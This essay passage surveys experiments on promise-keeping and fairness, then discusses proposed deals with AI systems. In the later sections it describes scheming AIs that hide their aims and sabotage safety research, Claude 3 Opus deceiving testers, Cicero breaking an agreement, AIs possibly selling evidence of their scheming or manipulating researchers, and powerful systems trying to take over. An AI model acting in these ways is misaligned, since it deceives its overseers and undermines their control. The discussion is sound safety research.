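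The British television show *Golden Balls* offered much larger prizes. At the end of each episode, two contestants secretly chose whether to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, each got half. If only one stole, that person got everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. In the episodes that Martijn van den Assem, Dennie van Dolder and Richard Thaler (2012) studied, the jackpots averaged more than $20,000, and slightly more than half of the contestants chose to split. They split more often when the jackpot was small compared with what the show usually offered.

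*Golden Balls* offers some evidence that strangers can keep their word even when the prize is large. But contestants may have done so partly to protect their reputations, since their friends and employers would see the episode and many people would think badly of someone who promised to split and then stole. Contestants also had a reason to steal that a final winner would not have, because neither player knew what the other would do and each might fear being cheated.

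### Sharing without a promise

If winners would share their luck without having promised to, losers don't depend entirely on the winner keeping a promise. In *An Experimental Solidarity Game*, Selten and Ockenfels (1995) put 120 people into groups of three. Each person had a two-in-three chance of winning 10 German marks and otherwise got nothing. Before the draw, everyone decided anonymously how much they would give, if they won, to a single loser or to each of two losers. Most chose to give substantial amounts.

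The largest group of participants, 36%, gave away the same total whether there was one loser or two. Selten and Ockenfels thought this was hard to explain as altruism, since two losers presumably need more help than one. These participants seem to have decided how much they were willing to lose in total. If winners think the same way, they may find it easier to keep a division that limits their total sacrifice than one that promises each loser a fixed amount.

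*Self-centered and other-regarding behavior in the solidarity game* reports a repeat of the experiment that only partly confirmed this pattern. When the experimenters held the group's total money constant instead of each winner's prize, most people gave each loser a fixed fraction of their winnings. *Types and patterns* (Ockenfels and Weimann 1999) found that eastern Germans behaved significantly more selfishly than western Germans, less than a decade after reunification. Such generosity probably depends on where and how people grew up, so a party can't assume that its rival will be as generous as its own citizens.

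The players fixed their gifts before the draw, so they could not go back on them after winning. The experiment therefore shows what people are willing to agree to, but not whether they would hand over the money afterwards.

The same problem arises in the experiments of Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, which came closest to Rawls's thought experiment. Groups of students had to agree on a principle for distributing income before they knew what they would earn. Most groups chose to maximise average income, provided that nobody fell below a guaranteed minimum. In some sessions the students then did paid work, and the experimenters redistributed their pay according to their group's principle. Groups generally still supported their principle after seeing their earnings, but the high earners could not refuse the redistribution.

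### How luck changes what seems fair

People may also change their minds about what is fair once they know who has been lucky, even if they have nothing to gain. Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020), in *When Fair Isn’t Fair*, ran experiments on this with 702 participants. In each task, two poor Kenyan families held 20 lottery tickets between them, and the family with the winning ticket received a $10 donation. A computer allocated ten tickets and the participant allocated the other ten. If the computer gave eight tickets to family A and two to family B, most participants gave two to A and eight to B, so that each family had ten.

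In some tasks, participants then learned that the winning ticket was one of the ten they had allocated, and could allocate those ten again. They usually changed their earlier choice, most often to give each family five. In 44% of all pairs of choices, participants first gave the families equal chances and then split the ten tickets equally. In 17%, they first gave the families equal chances and stuck with that choice.

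These changes undermine the original aim. A participant who plans to reallocate this way gives family A a 40% chance of winning with the computer's tickets and another 25% with the participant's own, 65% in total. No participant remarked on this conflict. Many explained both choices in the same words, such as "equal chance", and one explained the change as "Same as before". Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude, though not necessarily a majority's, is to follow a simple rule of treating the families equally at whatever point one has to choose.

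People who follow this rule would treat victory as luck and honor an agreement to split the proceeds evenly. They might share them even if they had signed nothing. They might be less reliable if the agreement gave 90% to the winner and 10% to the loser, though they would err by giving the loser more than 10%.

Sticking to an earlier view of fairness does not always favour the losers. Andreoni and colleagues borrow an example from the economist Mark Machina, in which a mother tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets the only treat. Abby wins, and Ben argues that his mother should toss again, since she preferred a coin toss to choosing one of them. She replies that he has had his chance. A winner who had agreed to a fair contest with no division could say the same to the losers.

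The experimenters also asked 72 people whether they wanted to give up the option of changing their allocation. About 41% of the answers favoured giving it up, 30% favoured keeping it, and the rest expressed no preference. People who had shown a greater tendency to switch were more likely to want to keep the option, apparently because they thought the later change was right. Similarly, a party that refuses to let its AI systems carry out a division automatically may expect to change its mind after winning, even if it sincerely intends to keep the agreement when it signs.

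None of these participants could keep the $10, whereas a winner has a stake in the division. Andreoni and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen in which the players did have a stake and revised their choices with "modest frequency" after chance had favoured one of them. The cause of these revisions is hard to identify, because people can return a favour only before the outcome is known, and afterwards may tell themselves self-serving stories or change their minds about what the other player would have done. All three could affect a winner at once.

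### Recognising an honest partner

A party deciding whether to sign a bargain has to predict whether its rival will keep it. Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan (1993) let groups of three strangers talk for half an hour and make promises if they wished. Each person then played a prisoner's dilemma with each of the others, choosing in private, and predicted each one's choice. About 74% of the choices were cooperative. Predictions that someone would cooperate were right about 81% of the time, and predictions that someone would cheat were right about 57% of the time.

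These figures imply that the players identified about 40% of the cheats and wrongly suspected about 11% of the honest people. That accuracy would be enough to make honesty the better plan in the two-power division. In the earlier calculation, a rival that never suspected honest parties had to detect about 8% of renegers, and a rival that wrongly suspected 11% of honest parties would have to detect about 18%.

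But the players were judging a person who would act within minutes and for a small amount of money. Negotiators would have to predict what a state or an AI system would do years later, after it had become far more powerful than any actor they had observed. The winner would also have much more to gain by cheating, and many people who cooperate over a few dollars may not do so when half of the future is at stake.

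Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett (2016) studied how people's moral views affect how much others trust them. In one of their dilemmas, someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by pushing a man in front of it. Participants thought a person who refused to push him was more trustworthy than one who would push him for the greater good. They also entrusted more money to the person who refused and expected to get more of it back. People who would push him lost less trust if they said the decision had been difficult.

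Dries Bostyn and Arne Roets (2017) confirmed the main result in studies they designed independently. In a later study across 22 countries, Everett and colleagues found that people trusted leaders less if they would sacrifice some people to save more, but trusted them more if they would help people in other countries as much as their own. People therefore seem to object to the willingness to harm someone for a good result, not to impartial concern for everyone.

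People may be wrong about who is trustworthy. Valerio Capraro and colleagues (2018) reported one such error in *People Making Deontological Judgments in the Trapdoor Dilemma Are Perceived to Be More Prosocial in Economic Games than They Actually Are*. A party that chose its partners by their answers to trolley problems would reject some honest consequentialists and accept some dishonest deontologists. A better test would be to ask potential partners what they think about breaking agreements, and to look at what they did when they could have broken one safely.

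Consequentialists also seem more willing to make deals with people whose values they reject. In an early draft, *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, Pelc reports two surveys of about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. The surveys asked about deals such as this one: a Democrat and a Republican, each about to donate to their own side, both give the money to an animal shelter instead. Large majorities were open to such deals. People who reasoned more like consequentialists were more open, and those with strong views on the issue were less open. The most common practical worry, especially among people with strong views, was whether the other side would keep its word.

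The people most willing to offer a division may be those whom others find hardest to trust, while those who oppose their rivals most intensely are reluctant to deal with them at all. Pelc asked people what they would accept, but did not observe whether they would honour a deal. The other side's promise also matters less in these examples than in a division, since two people can give to the shelter at the same time.

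### Why an AI system would doubt a human promise

Some researchers now want to offer to pay AI systems later, perhaps even with a share of future resources. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, explains one version. A schemer is an AI that secretly pursues aims its makers did not intend while pretending to share theirs. The schemer in this version is too weak to have a good chance of taking power, and it expects more capable successors, probably with different aims, to replace it. It might therefore be willing to confess its real aims, stop sabotaging safety research, or report weaknesses in the company's security. In return, the company would give money to a foundation that would later use it for the AI's purposes.

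The humans are the prospective winner in this deal. By the time their largest obligation comes due, they will have had the AI's help and will no longer need it, and the AI may not be running. The AI will have done its part first, which Hobbes thought was enough to bind the other side.

Redwood Research calls the difficulty of making credible promises to AI systems a fundamental bottleneck. AI systems are not legal persons, so they can't sue a company that breaks its word. Many humans may think that AI systems have no interests worth respecting. Companies can also train an AI to believe falsehoods, including that a foundation exists or that its money has arrived. Negotiating is also risky for the AI, because the humans remember anything it reveals about its aims, while it normally forgets the conversation.

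Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that researchers routinely put AI systems in simulated situations without telling them, to see how they behave. An AI that gets a generous offer has reason to suspect another test. Alexa Pan, who studies these deals at Redwood, told Transformer that developers have an especially strong incentive to trick their systems into revealing their real aims.

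A company can make up for some distrust by offering more, though Redwood Research points out that an implausibly high offer may itself look like a trick. How much more it has to offer depends on the AI's values. If an AI with linear values would otherwise have 1 unit and thinks there is a 50% chance the humans will keep their promise, a promise of 200 units is about as good to it as a certain 100. An AI with logarithmic values would need a promise of 10,000 units to match a certain 100, because half of log₁₀(10,000) is 2, which is log₁₀(100). Such an AI is easily satisfied by a payment it is sure to get but needs a much larger promise to make up for doubt, so making the promise believable helps much more than making it larger.

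### Trustees, early payments and a public record

Redwood Research proposes a foundation whose trustees would have a duty to represent the AI's interests, as far as this was legal and did not endanger humanity. The AI would then have to trust the trustees more than the company. Most of the money would probably stay invested until the world was stable and researchers had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the bargain.

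In a similar scheme, the company would sign ordinary contracts with several people the AI trusted. They could sue the company if it didn't pay, and would make the AI a promise, not legally binding, to spend the money as it wished. The person who suggested this later came to think that most of the credibility would come from the honesty of particular people rather than from legal or technical devices. The promise experiments support choosing people who have given their own word over officials who inherit the duty, although about a quarter of those who promised did not keep their word.

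The second idea is for a company to pay early when an AI can demonstrate something useful right away, such as a flaw in the company's security. Redwood Research thinks such payments would help build a record of kept promises, which later AI systems could learn about in training. Transformer describes a further proposal by Lukas Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton, under which companies would mark genuine offers with an "honest" label that they never used falsely, and would compensate AI systems they had deceived in safety tests. The companies would have to give up some useful tests to protect the label.

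Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic have already kept one promise of this kind. They tested whether Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, would stop deceiving its testers if it could object openly to tasks it didn't want to do. In some versions they offered to give up to $4,000 to causes of its choice if it objected. According to Transformer, the model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. But offering money made no more difference than offering to take the model's objections to Fish. The result suggests that the model responded to being heard, and is little evidence of whether it would trust a payment due in ten years.

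Early payments also test human honesty only while honesty costs little and is useful. A company that pays $4,000 today, when it wants future AI systems to cooperate, has a reputational reason to pay. If humans later become secure and have all the AI help they need, that reason will disappear, as it does for any final winner. A long record of small payments is still some evidence of the promisors' character, but an AI might reasonably give it much less weight than Redwood hopes. Asking for a small share would help the AI more, since the humans would gain little by keeping that share for themselves.

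Some offers could make matters worse. Transformer points out that an AI offered $5,000 for each proof of its own past scheming might scheme more and keep the evidence to sell. Others worry that researchers who feel indebted to an AI will be easier for it to manipulate, or will start making private bargains that no government has approved.

### Whether an AI system would keep its side

The humans have to trust the AI as well. A deal that an AI accepts in one conversation may not affect what it does in another, since it may not remember the deal. Redwood Research suggests adding a summary of the agreement to later prompts or, preferably, training the AI on documents about it. This could ensure that the AI knows about the deal, but not that the AI keeps it.

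Cicero, a system that Meta built in 2022 to play the board game Diplomacy, shows how an AI can break agreements without planning to deceive anyone. Players in Diplomacy negotiate alliances that nobody can enforce, and each would most like to win alone. Cicero based its messages to other players on the moves it was planning at the time, but it made a new plan each turn, so its promises were much like the sincere forecasts that Singer described. *AI Deception* (Park et al., 2024) describes a game in which Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia after agreeing not to. When the human playing Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to betray it. This is Machiavelli's excuse, and any winner can use it if it doesn't have to prove that the other side would have broken the agreement.

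Cicero was a specialised system trained to play Diplomacy well, so it is weak evidence about later systems whose makers train them to be honest. But it shows that a system can be truthful about its present plans and still be unreliable. Before agreeing to a division, a party would want to know whether a rival AI would keep the agreement after its plans changed.

Redwood Research has one reason to think an AI would keep its side of a deal even if humans could check only much later. The AI would own a stake in a future that humans controlled, and would lose that stake if humans lost control or found out it had cheated. This reason holds only if the AI cannot take more for itself, so Redwood focuses on AI systems with less than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. It expects powerful systems that always want more resources to ignore such offers and try to take over.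 It thinks deals might still be possible with a system that had a substantial chance of winning, provided each extra unit of resources was worth less to it than the last.
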